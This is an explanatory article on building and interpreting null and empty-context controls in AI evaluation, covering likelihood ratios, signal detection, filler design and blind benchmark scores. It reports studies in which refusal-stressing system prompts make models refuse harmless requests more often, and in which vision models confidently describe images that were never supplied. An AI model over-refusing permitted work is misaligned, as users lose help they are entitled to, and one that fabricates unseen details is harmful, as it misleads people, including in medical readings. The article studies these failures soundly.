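# Null and empty-context controls in AI evaluation: how to build them and how to read them

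## What a null arm is and why an evaluation needs one

A null control, or null arm, is a condition of an evaluation in which what the test is meant to detect is absent. The evaluator runs the same test on it and counts how often the test registers a success. Laboratory scientists call this a negative control. Examples in AI evaluation include a question about a picture without the picture, a paper with no planted mistakes, and an agent that does nothing. The score on a null arm shows how much of the main result would have appeared even if what the test is meant to detect were absent.

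Suppose someone builds a tool that looks for errors in documents. They plant an error in each of 20 documents, run the tool, and it flags 18. That sounds good, but it means rather little until somebody runs the tool on 20 documents without errors. If it flags one of those, it is a decent detector. If it flags 18 of those as well, then it flags nine documents in ten whatever they contain, and a weighted coin would do the job more cheaply. Here is the happier case:

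| | Error present | No error |
|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the document | 18 | 1 |
| Tool stays silent | 2 | 19 |
| Total | 20 | 20 |

The left column is a positive control, a condition in which the evaluator knows that what the test looks for is present, so a working test must respond. The right column is the null arm. Sensitivity is the share of cases with something to detect in which the test reports it, here 18/20 or 0.90. The false-positive rate is the share of cases with nothing to detect in which the test reports a detection, here 1/20 or 0.05. (Medical writers usually give specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate.) Each rate is calculated from its own column, so an evaluator can't get the false-positive rate by running more positive controls.

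Dividing the flag rate on documents with an error by the flag rate on documents without one gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a flag is when a document has an error. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information*, a review of how medical researchers display test accuracy, defines the ratio as sensitivity divided by one minus specificity.

| False flags out of 20 | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a flagged document has an error, if 1 in 10 documents does |
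|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 18 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 3.6 | 29% |
| 18 | 0.90 | 1 | 10% |

By the rough guide in *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies*, a ratio above 10 means a large and often conclusive increase in likelihood, 2 to 5 means a small increase, and 1 means no change. The same 18 catches can produce a ratio in any of these ranges.

The last column follows from Bayes's theorem, which multiplies the odds before a flag by the likelihood ratio to get the odds after it. If one document in ten is bad, the starting odds are 1 to 9. A ratio of 18 raises them to 18 to 9, so a flagged document has a two in three chance of being bad. If only one document in a thousand has an error, about 98 in 100 of the same good detector's flags are wrong. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), an account of automated graders at the education company MagicSchool,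 reports this problem in production: once real failures become rare, false positives far outnumber them even at a false-positive rate as low as 1%.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) go further in *Phantom Evidence*. They argue that the strength of a result depends almost entirely on the denominator, the chance of a convincing output when the target is absent, because genuine successes nearly always look convincing and so the numerator can't vary much. The denominator also grows when someone tries many analyses and reports the best. The table supports their argument, since catching all 20 planted errors would raise the ratio only from 18 to 20, while a second false flag would cut it to 9. They concede that this is an approximation and that it is weaker when tests miss many targets.

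Tests of AI peer review tend to count the errors a system catches without measuring its false positives. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, caught 71, and the worst caught 30. But the best run produced 512 review comments, about 51 per paper, and a run of the same model without reasoning produced 704 while catching only 66. Nobody knows how many of the other comments were right, because the original papers had faults of their own that nobody had assessed. Litvak acknowledges that the benchmark does not measure false positives. The 71 out of 100 is therefore a sensitivity, and a reader cannot calculate a likelihood ratio from it without a false-positive rate. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, compared eleven earlier systems and benchmarks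 and found only one with a full false-positive test on clean inputs.

### Four things an evaluator can remove

Clean documents are only one kind of null arm. What an arm can show depends on what the evaluator took out.

A null arm with the input removed shows whether the test needs that input. This empty-context control gives the model the question without the image, passage, documents or memory it refers to, and the resulting score is the model's blind score. If a model answers questions about photographs nearly as well without the photographs, its score depends little on vision. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe a similar problem in neuroscience, where researchers use image generators to reconstruct what a person saw from brain activity. The generator can produce a photorealistic picture even when the brain signal contributes almost nothing. In their example, 95% of genuine reconstructions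 look realistic and so do 90% of spurious ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.06. If the test is instead whether the reconstruction picks out the true image from 100 candidates, and genuine ones succeed 90% of the time and spurious ones 1%, the ratio for the same pictures is 90. These figures are illustrative, and the authors note that they chose the example from their own earlier work.

Another kind of null arm keeps the input and removes only the target, such as an error, a threat or a false premise. The clean document in the opening example is one of these, and it shows whether a detector reports problems that aren't there. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026), a benchmark of flawed requests to recommendation systems, built such cases in pairs. A language model first wrote a request that the visible data could satisfy, then made a flawed version by adding one faulty premise and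 leaving the rest nearly unchanged.

When the grader itself is in doubt, the evaluator replaces the competent answer or working agent with a blank page, the same sentence for every question, or the record of an agent that took no action. The resulting score is the floor, the score reached without the tested ability, by chance, by habit or by doing nothing. Human graders have floors too. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, cited by Kamitani and Shirakawa, blinded reviewers mistook 32% of scientific abstracts written by ChatGPT for genuine ones.

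An evaluator who claims that a change to a prompt or a training step had an effect needs an arm without the change. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, describe a brain-stimulation experiment in which some participants got electrodes with a current, some got electrodes without one, and some got nothing. The electrodes without a current were a sham control, which keeps the disturbance of the treatment but removes the part being tested. The participants who got nothing were expected to show no short-term change in motor learning, but some of them showed a significant change in response accuracy. Something other than stimulation may therefore have changed accuracy in the other groups too.

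An evaluation can pass one of these checks and fail another. A benchmark's questions may require the image, for example, while its grader still gives marks for an empty reply. The expected score on a null arm is not always zero. Hunter and colleagues point out that when the outcome is a ratio of two measurements, "no effect" is 1. Random guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test scores 25% on average.

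### Where the idea comes from

Kamitani and Shirakawa trace the null arm to Francis Bacon, who four centuries ago, in the *Novum Organum*, asked investigators to draw up a table of absence to check that a property is absent where it should be. Chemists do this with a blank, a vessel that goes through the whole procedure with the same solvents and reagents but no sample. Any signal from the blank comes from contamination or the instrument.

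Biologists usually run the negative control alongside a positive one. Hunter and colleagues give the example of a search for compounds that stop bacteria from building biofilm, a protective coating that can make the bacteria harder to kill with antibiotics. Wells with no compound should show 0% inhibition, and wells with an antibiotic already known to work should show 100%. If either set of wells gives a different result, even promising readings for the new compounds may be unreliable.

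Epidemiologists often cannot run experiments, so they look at records of who was exposed to what and who fell ill. In such records, a third factor can always produce an association without a causal link. In *Negative Controls*, Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010) proposed borrowing the laboratory's precaution by testing for an association that cannot be causal. Hunter and colleagues repeat the example of a study of air pollution and deaths. Today's pollution cannot have caused yesterday's deaths. If it still predicts them, something else, perhaps the season, links the two and may also affect the main result. OHDSI's *Method Validity*, a chapter in a handbook for research on health records, gives the general principle of testing a method on questions whose answers are already known.

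Epidemiologists have also described how negative controls can fail. A null result on the control can come from two opposite biases that cancel out, according to the review *Negative controls*, and a non-null result can come from a flaw that the main analysis does not share. The guidance paper *Negative controls and how to use them* therefore asks researchers to define the source of the bias and its expected direction in advance. That seems right for AI evaluation too, because someone who adds a null arm without deciding what it should catch can easily explain away any result.

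### Discriminating well and saying yes often

The noise-only trial comes from psychology. In the experiments behind signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, an observer answers yes or no on each trial to whether there was a faint light or tone, and on some trials there is none. A yes is a hit if there was a signal and a false alarm if there wasn't. *TriggerBench* (2026), which tests whether language models remember to act when a later cue calls for it, also includes noise-only trials. In these negative variants, the model should stay silent, and any intervention counts as a false alarm.

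The theory treats the observer as someone with a certain amount of evidence on each trial, who says yes when the evidence passes a threshold. Two separate facts then lie behind any hit rate: how well the evidence separates signal from noise, and where the threshold sits. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to the question of when a language model should act, gives the standard formulas, with H for the hit rate and FA for the false-alarm rate:

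d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations. The first quantity, d′, is discriminability. The second, c, is the criterion, and a low value means a readiness to say yes. (Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", which invites confusion with the medical sense of the word, the plain hit rate.)

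Suppose one error-finding tool flags 18 of 20 bad documents and 10 of 20 clean ones, and another flags 10 of 20 bad documents and 2 of 20 clean ones. They separate bad documents from clean ones equally well. Since z(0.9) is 1.28, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is −1.28, d′ is 1.28 for both. The first tool scores higher on planted errors alone, 90% to 50%, because it has a lower threshold, with c at −0.64 against +0.64. Under the assumptions of the model, raising that threshold could make it perform like the second.

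Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, counted a refusal as a yes, unsafe requests as the signal and harmless requests as the noise-only trials. They tested 13 models under eight families of system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. The average criterion was 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering, and the difference had the same direction in all 13 models. The effect on discriminability was much smaller (partial η² of 0.080, against 0.286 for the criterion), and its direction varied between models. An evaluation with only harmful requests would have recorded the refusal prompts as a safety improvement, even though much of the gain came from a greater tendency to refuse any request. The three proprietary frontier models responded to only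 28 to 30 requests each, so the result depends mostly on the open-weight models.

The formulas also assume that evidence has the same spread on signal and noise trials. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found unequal spreads in every model it examined, with slopes of 0.52 to 0.84 on a plot where equal spreads would give a slope of 1. A d′ computed from a single pair of rates is therefore an approximation, and it can change somewhat even when only the threshold has moved.

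### Reading the two arms together

An evaluation with a null arm and a positive control has four possible patterns of results. "Quiet" here means a score at the level the evaluator expects when there is nothing to detect.

| | Positive control responds | Positive control is quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Null arm is quiet | The test discriminates. Its results on unknown cases count as evidence. | The test is inert or too weak. Its silence means nothing. |
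| Null arm responds | The test reacts to something besides the target. Only the gap between the arms counts. | Something is wrong with the set-up. No result is usable yet. |

The top left is the desired result, and the likelihood ratio then measures how strong the evidence from a positive result is. When both arms respond, the size of the gap matters. Rates of 90% and 25% carry some information, but 95% and 90% carry almost none. The bottom right has ordinary causes, even though it looks absurd. Somebody may have swapped the labels, or the tool may react to a side effect of the planting, as when a detector responds to length and the errors were planted by deleting sentences.

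The top right is the dangerous case because half of it looks like success. A program that prints "no errors found" for every document will raise no false flags on 20 clean documents, and an excellent detector might do the same. Their results on the null arm would then be identical, and testing 20,000 more clean documents would not separate them. Twenty documents with planted errors would, because the detector might flag 18 while the program would flag none. The program is inert, meaning its output is the same whether or not the target is present, and its likelihood ratio is zero divided by zero.

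Real systems come close to this. Zubeldia and colleagues tested two open-weight reviewers tuned for machine-learning papers, and these caught at most 2.8% of the planted errors, even in machine-learning papers. If one of them finds nothing wrong with a paper, that is almost no evidence that the paper is sound.

Drug regulators have long dealt with this problem. When a new drug does no better than a placebo, either the drug doesn't work or the trial could not have shown it working. In the second case, the trial lacks assay sensitivity, which a guideline quoted by EFSPI (2024), the European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, defines as the ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. One remedy is to add a third group that gets a drug already proven to work. If the proven drug beats the placebo and the new one doesn't, the new drug's result can't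 be blamed on a trial that was unable to detect an effect.

However, a positive control only shows that a reviewer can detect the kind of target it contains. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors at three levels of severity, and almost every system detected blatant errors more often, on average, than subtle ones. A reviewer that notices percentages adding up to more than 100 may still miss a figure whose second decimal differs between the abstract and the body. If the evaluator planted only blatant errors and the reviewer later finds nothing wrong with a paper, that is evidence that the paper has no blatant errors, but it could still have many small ones.

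## Choosing what to remove and what to put in its place

Suppose an evaluator tests how much supplied context helps a model by asking every question with and without it and subtracting the scores. The context might be a passage from a search engine, a scanned page or a file of instructions. The difference includes the effect of the information and the effects of other changes to the prompt. The prompt with the context is longer, has different formatting, and may contain an extra image, and any of these can change the answers.

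What the evaluator puts in the empty place decides which of these differences remain.

| Filler | What it keeps from the real-context arm | What the gap between the real context and the filler measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only the question | Relevance, length, format and the presence of any text, all together |
| Neutral string such as "N/A" | The slot in the prompt | Relevance and length, plus any format inside the context |
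| Blank of the same size | The number, size and position of the images | Everything visible on the page |
| Shuffled content | The size, and the same words or image patches | The order of the content |
| Irrelevant real text | Length, format and readable prose | Relevance |

The right filler depends on what the comparison is for. A company deciding whether to pay for a search system should use an empty context as the control, because the model would have no retrieved text without the system. Someone who claims that a model uses the retrieved information needs a sham control, such as irrelevant text of the same length and format.

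*Does More Retrieved Evidence Help Visual Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Diffusion Language Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares three fillers. Its system answers questions about charts from images of retrieved pages, and must decide whether to give the model a second page as well as the top-ranked one. The system measures the model's uncertainty about the answer with the second page, then with a filler in the same slot, and adds the page if it yields lower uncertainty. Leaving the slot empty would have changed the number of images and the layout of the input as well as the content.

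| Filler used as the reference | Final accuracy | Questions where the system added the second page |
|---|---|---|
| White blank of the same size | 30.60% | 48.96% |
| The page with its patches shuffled | 29.56% | 55.60% |
| An unrelated real page | 29.12% | 53.40% |

These accuracies are for the whole system after it has chosen its pages, and don't show how well a model answers when given a blank. Always passing only the top page scored 29.96%. The procedure scored higher than that with the white blank and lower with the other two fillers, probably because a shuffled or unrelated page confuses the model, which makes almost any real page look helpful by comparison. But the best and worst fillers differ by only 37 questions out of 2,500, in one run of one model.

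### Matching the length

Irrelevant text is a fair comparison only if it is as long as the text it replaces. Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026) initially failed to match the lengths in *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, and documented the correction. They tested six small models on 199 multiple-choice questions from the Bangladesh bar examination, each in Bangla and in English. The models answered with no legal context, with retrieved sections of law, or with irrelevant sections. The researchers planned to make the irrelevant text as long as the retrieved text, but their first version was about a quarter of that length, so a difference in results between those two conditions could have come from relevance or from the extra 1,500 characters.

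The rebuilt arm had a median length of 2,000 characters, against 2,002 for the retrieved law. Its filler came from sections in the question's language that neither of the study's two search methods had returned for that question. In 11 of the 398 question-language pairs, the filler still had some overlap with the retrieved law.

The scores below are for three of the original models, with retrieval by a search engine that matches on meaning. A model gets credit only if it picks the right answer in all four orderings of the options, so random guessing scores 0.39%.

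| Model and language | No context | Irrelevant law | Retrieved law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, English | 8.5% | 4.0% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, English | 14.6% | 13.6% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, English | 28.1% | 25.1% | 50.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Bangla | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Bangla | 2.5% | 6.5% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Bangla | 9.5% | 11.1% | 28.6% |

In English, all six models did worse with irrelevant law than with no context, by 1.0 to 4.6 points. In Bangla, four did better, one did worse and one stayed the same. Comparing against no context therefore understates the value of relevance in English and mostly overstates it in Bangla. For Qwen3.5-2B in Bangla, retrieved law raised the score by 20.6 points compared with no context and 16.6 compared with irrelevant law. Each question is worth half a point, so a four-point shift is eight questions, and all six models answered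 the same questions. I would not read much into any single result, but nobody could have predicted the direction of the shift.

The choice of null arm also affected whether further training on legal questions appeared to make the models rely more on supplied law. This was measured as the benefit of retrieved law after training minus the benefit before. For Llama-3.2-3B in Bangla, the benefit increased by 8.1 points relative to no context (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 12.6), but by only 2.9 points relative to irrelevant law (−1.8 to 7.7). Training had raised the model's score with irrelevant law from 4.0% to 8.4%, while its score with no context fell from 6.5% to 5.7%, so much of the apparent improvement in using the law was an improvement in handling a page of legal text, relevant or not.

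Qwen3.5-4B in Bangla showed the opposite pattern. The difference was 3.5 points relative to no context and 5.9 relative to irrelevant law, and only the 5.9-point difference has an interval that excludes zero. An evaluator who used only one of these two controls would have reached a different conclusion about each model depending on which one they used.

### How irrelevant the text should be

Irrelevant text can range from a neighbouring paragraph to text on an unrelated subject. Bar examination answer keys don't name the section of law that settles each question, so Mahadi and colleagues also built 150 questions for which they knew the deciding section. In one arm, they supplied that section with four others from the same act. In another, they replaced the deciding section with another from the same act, which kept the subject and the number of sections constant.

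Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 38.7% with no law, 49.3% with five related sections that did not include the deciding one, and 57.3% with the deciding section. More than half of its gain came without the deciding section. Gemma-4-E2B scored 70.0%, 69.3% and 84.7% in the same conditions, so its whole gain depended on the deciding section. Related sections may contain partial clues, and they may also make a model less likely to change its answer when the options are reordered. They are therefore a good filler for testing whether a particular passage matters, but a poor one for testing whether legal text helps at all, because the control already includes some of that help.

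In *Found but Not Read*, Xia, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave a model images of 16 pages from a long document and asked about something on those pages. Adding text that software had extracted from the same pages raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points, even though the images already contained the answer. To test whether any block of text would help, they also gave the model text from a different document, packed in the same way and to the same limit. In this control, they never paired a document with its own text or text from a related source.

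The foreign text had no measurable effect on accuracy. When the pages with the answer were absent, it changed accuracy by 0.0 points on questions that needed two pages (interval −1.3 to 1.3) and by −0.9 points on questions that needed one (−2.7 to 0.9). With the right pages present, the changes were +1.9 and −1.7 points, and neither was statistically significant. Irrelevant text was therefore harmless here, although it apparently hurt performance on the English bar questions. The two tests differ in models, tasks and scoring, so an evaluator can't assume that an effect measured on someone else's benchmark will be the same size on their own.

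### Removing context in steps

Removing context a little at a time can show how much of it a model needs, but it is hard to change only one thing at each step. Xia and colleagues tested how the benefit of extracted text depends on finding the right pages. Deleting those pages would also have shortened the input, so they replaced each page they removed with a lower-ranked one, keeping the total at 16. On questions with two answer pages, the benefit fell from 12.5 points with both pages present to 6.6 with one and 3.0 with none.

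Those last 3.0 points needed checking, because answers tend to recur in abstracts and page headers. A search of the extracted text found the answer in 4.8% of the two-page questions and 12.4% of the one-page questions. After those questions were dropped, a benefit of 2.8 points remained on both kinds. Searching a null arm for the answer takes little effort, and anyone who removes context should do it.

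Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, used a longer ladder. They asked an AI agent to build a simple predictive model for a scientific task and compared it with the deep learning model in the published study. Their score is

(agent's model − trivial predictor) / (published model − trivial predictor)

where the trivial predictor gives a constant or follows a fixed rule. A score of 0 means that the agent did no better than the trivial predictor, and 1 means that it matched the published result. They then cut the agent's information over eight levels on nine tasks.

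| Level | Text from the study | Training data | Test inputs | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full paper | All rows | Yes | 0.88 |
| 2 | Abstract | All rows | Yes | 0.83 |
| 3 | None | All rows | Yes | 0.82 |
| 4 | Abstract | Half | Yes | 0.80 |
| 5 | Abstract | A tenth | Yes | 0.62 |
| 6 | Abstract | None | Yes | 0.17 |
| 7 | Abstract | None | Row identifiers only | 0.00 |
| 8 | None | None | Row identifiers only | 0.00 |

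The agent needed data but hardly needed the paper. Only levels 6 to 8 differ significantly from level 1, so the fall to 0.62 with a tenth of the data may be partly due to chance.

Level 3 drops the abstract, and level 4 brings it back while halving the data, so the step between them changes two things. Comparing level 2 with level 4 isolates the effect of halving the data, a drop from 0.83 to 0.80. Level 8 isn't quite empty, because the agent still saw the names and types of the columns.

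The experiment also shows that removing material can take out more than the evaluator meant to test. All eight levels left out the task's instruction file. On one task, predicting finger forces from neural recordings, the agent scored 0.15 at level 1 and 1.01 in the main experiment, where it had the file. The file included an instruction to fit a separate model for each subject and direction of movement, and the lack of that instruction probably explains the lower score. An evaluator who had looked only at the eight levels would have concluded that the full paper was of little use for the task.

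### Why an empty prompt is not neutral

A model still assigns higher probability to some answers than to others when its input gives no evidence for any of them. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021) demonstrated this with GPT-3, an early large language model. The prompt contained a few labeled film reviews as examples, followed by "N/A" in place of the review to be classified. A neutral model would have split its probability evenly between positive and negative, but GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%.

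They used this measurement to correct the model's answers, dividing each answer's probability by its probability under the content-free input, then rescaling so that the results add up to one. Suppose the model gives a real review a 58% probability of being positive. Dividing 0.58 by 0.618 gives 0.94, and dividing 0.42 by 0.382 gives 1.10. After rescaling, the probability of positive is 46%, so the model's answer changes to negative.

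The quality of the correction depends on the filler. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei and colleagues (2023) found that words typical of a task can themselves push a model towards one label. Because "N/A" does not reveal this bias, they used random words from the task's own texts instead. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) dropped the artificial input and estimated the bias from a batch of real inputs.

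The same preferences affect blind scores. If a model answers B whenever it has no information, and B is correct for 40% of the questions, it scores 40% without context, not the 25% expected from guessing. These preferences can be very large. When Llama-3.2-1B was given retrieved legal text in Bangla, its accuracy varied by 57.3 points depending on the position of the right answer. Mahadi and colleagues rotated the options and gave credit only if the model answered correctly every time, so a model that always picks the same letter scores zero.

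The no-context arm contained the heading "LEGAL CONTEXT" followed by the words "NO CONTEXT PROVIDED", under a standing instruction to use the supplied law where relevant. This sensibly keeps the format constant, but it also signals to the model that something is missing. In a test with free-form answers, a model might respond to such a notice by declining to answer. An evaluator can check whether the filler's wording affects the score by running the null arm with two or three different neutral strings.

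### Instruction files and skills for agents

Developers now routinely give AI agents files of advice. A file called AGENTS.md describes a code repository to the agent working in it, and a "skill" is a reusable set of instructions for a type of task. As with other supplied context, testing whether these files help first requires an arm without the file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) included one and found that repository files made no significant change in how often the agents succeeded, even though the agents followed the instructions and tested and explored more as a result.

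Making such an arm empty takes care because an agent can look for the file itself. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) deleted AGENTS.md from the workspace in every condition, so agents could get its contents only if the experimenters put them in the prompt. *Agent Skills Matter* (2026) used a weaker control. It left the skill installed and used the prompt to tell the agent not to open it, warning that doing so would fail the condition even if the task succeeded. Part of the gap between that paper's arms could come from the warning.

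Both arms should also run at the same time. For some tasks, *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) compared skill runs with earlier no-skill runs, and it acknowledges that the hosted model may have changed in between.

Comparing results with and without a file can't separate the effect of good advice from the effect of extra text, so some experimenters add a placebo file. Huang (*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, 2026) gave nine model configurations 56 data-science tasks with a machine-written skill, no skill, or a guide to office supplies. The guide had the same headings and wrapper as the skill, and its length was within 1% of the skill's. Pass rates were 67.5% with the skill, 68.3% without one, and 66.9% with the guide. The skill beat the guide by 0.6 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 3.4. Huang calls the guide a control rather than a harmless placebo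 because irrelevant instructions can also change a model's behaviour.

This experiment had no positive control, as Huang acknowledges, so it doesn't show that these tasks could have detected the benefit of a well-written skill. *SkillCenter* (2026) included such a control, using tasks with conventions that appeared only in the right skill. On those tasks, the right skill made a decisive difference when the model lacked the knowledge. In the same paper, skills retrieved by keyword never beat irrelevant skills of the same length.

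A placebo can also contain material that improves performance. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (İşcan, 2026) tested a skill that tells a model to code in the manner of the philosopher Karl Popper, by trying to refute its own attempts. A very small model got eight tries at each problem and passed if any of them worked. It solved 34.8% of the problems with no skill, 56.7% with the full skill, 56.7% with only the skill's section headings, and about 54.3% with a placebo of the same length. The full Popperian procedure therefore had no detectable benefit over its headings alone. However, the placebo contained generic advice on good programming, so its 19.5-point gain could have come from either the advice or the extra text. The experiment compares the Popperian skill with ordinary good practice, and doesn't measure the effect of irrelevant text of the same length.

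Evaluators can also spoil a no-skill arm after running it, by using its results to choose which tasks to count. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) gives an example. Suppose a model passes a certain task 70% of the time with or without a skill. In three no-skill runs, it passes all three with probability 0.7³, or about 0.34. When it does, a rule of skipping the skill wherever the model already succeeds records a score of 100% for that task, while always using the skill has an expected score of 70%. On average, the rule gains about 10 points (0.34 × 30) from luck alone. In the paper's audit, none of these rules showed a statistically significant improvement when scored on separate runs.

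The opposite selection, keeping only cases where the skill helped, exaggerates the skill's benefit. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review of skill experiments, describes an experiment that kept only the pairs of task and model in which every skill had raised the pass rate by at least four points. The version of the study it examined did not state whether the experimenters measured the final effect on fresh runs. If they did not, lucky runs in the skill arm and unlucky runs in the no-skill arm would both inflate the measured benefit.

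### Splitting a gain with three arms

Suppose two search tools each raise a model's score on 400 questions from 52% to 61%. If the only control is a no-context arm, the tools look equally good. The evaluator then adds a second control for each tool, replacing its output with irrelevant text of the same length and format.

| | No context | Irrelevant text | Relevant text | Effect of extra text | Effect of relevance | Total gain |
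|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 52% | 47% | 61% | −5 | +14 | +9 |
| Tool B | 52% | 59% | 61% | +7 | +2 | +9 |

The effect of extra text is the score in the irrelevant arm minus the score in the no-context arm. The effect of relevance is the score in the relevant arm minus the score in the irrelevant arm. The two effects always add up to the total effect, which is the relevant score minus the no-context score, because the irrelevant score cancels out. Tool A gains 14 points from relevant information but loses 5 to the longer prompt, so its developers might raise the score by shortening the passages. Any text of the same shape would have provided most of tool B's benefit.

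Each effect needs its own margin of error. Since the same questions appear in every arm, the evaluator counts the questions that changed. Suppose tool A's relevant text turned 80 wrong answers into right ones, compared with the irrelevant text, and 24 right answers into wrong ones. The effect is (80 − 24)/400, or 14 points. With b gains, c losses and n questions, an approximate 95% margin is

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

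The margin is 4.8 points, which gives an interval from about 9 to 19. If tool B's relevant text produced 40 gains and 32 losses, its effect is 2 points with a margin of 4.2, which is compatible with relevance having no effect.

The split depends on the filler. A model may ignore obviously unrelated text but struggle with text that is nearly on topic. The "effect of extra text" would then be near zero with the first filler and negative with the second. An evaluator who can run a fourth arm should use it for a second kind of irrelevant text and report both splits if they differ.

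## Running a benchmark without its input

An evaluator can get a model's blind score by running a benchmark once more without the input it is meant to test the model on, such as the image or the passage. Everything else stays the same, including the questions, answer options, prompt, settings and grader.

The evaluator should check the format of the blind replies before comparing scores. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) tested visual judgments with questions that allowed only the replies A and B. In the version without hints, GPT-4o never replied in that format when it had no image, so its blind score was 65.6 points below its sighted score. If it had always answered A, it would have scored 50%, and the gap would have been about 16 points. The evaluator should therefore count refusals and unreadable answers separately from wrong answers.

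The same benchmark pairs each question with two images that have opposite correct answers, which fixes the blind score in advance. Without an image, the two versions are identical, so a model that gives the same valid answer to both gets exactly one right. Four other models scored exactly 50% without images.

Much of this practice comes from research on text. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak and colleagues (2018) removed the premise and found that classifiers still did much better on several datasets than always picking the most common label. People who have to write a contradiction tend to use words such as "nobody", and a classifier can learn that pattern. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension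 Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) removed either the passage or the question from reading tests and got surprisingly good scores on some of them. In *Artifacts or Abduction?*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave language models only the answer options of multiple-choice questions, and the models usually did better than always picking the most common answer. They suggested that a model can sometimes work out the missing question from the options, so a model that succeeds without the question has not necessarily memorized the answers.

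### Describing images that aren't there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) applied the test to leading 2025 vision-language models, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They measured how often a model describes an image it was not given, which they call the mirage rate, and separately how often it answers correctly without the image.

To measure the mirage rate, the researchers wrote 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, such as what a license plate says or whether a chest X-ray looks abnormal. They sent the questions without images or further instructions, and the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas license plate number and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked about the same non-existent tissue slide, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified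 heart muscle.

Mirage rates depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. With a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models had mirage rates of 90% to 100%. Models behind consumer chat interfaces detected the missing image more often, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" brought their mirage rates back up. In a separate test, Gemini-3-Pro diagnosed five kinds of absent medical image 200 times each and reported disease much more often than normal findings. That prompt also falsely stated that there was one attachment.

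The measured rate also includes slightly more than the definition of a mirage covers. GPT-5, as the grader, checked each reply for a mention of the missing image or a sign of doubt. Every other reply counted as a mirage, so a terse answer with no visual detail would count too.

### How much accuracy survives

Asadi and colleagues ran four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks, with and without the visual input. Three benchmarks cover general subjects (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three cover medicine and biology (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). The prompts told the model to answer from the image even when it was missing. The mirage score is the blind accuracy divided by the sighted accuracy. Each model's average mirage score was between 70% and 80%. Benchmark averages ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper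 end.

These ratios look worse than they are, because a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right by luck. Take a test with four options on which a model scores 60% sighted and 45% blind. The raw ratio is 45/60, or 75%. Random guessing scores 25%, so the model is 35 points above chance with the images and 20 points above chance without them:

(blind − chance) / (sighted − chance) = (45 − 25) / (60 − 25) = 57%

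The correction is larger when there are fewer options. VQA-RAD, as used in the study, has 430 yes-or-no questions. If a model gets 75% of them right with the images and guesses at random without them, its expected accuracy without images is 50%, which gives a mirage score of 67% but a chance-corrected ratio of zero.

The study published enough counts to correct nine of its results. Chance is 25% for MMMU-Pro, which has four options in this version, and 20% for the other two benchmarks, which have five.

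| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Chance-corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
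| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

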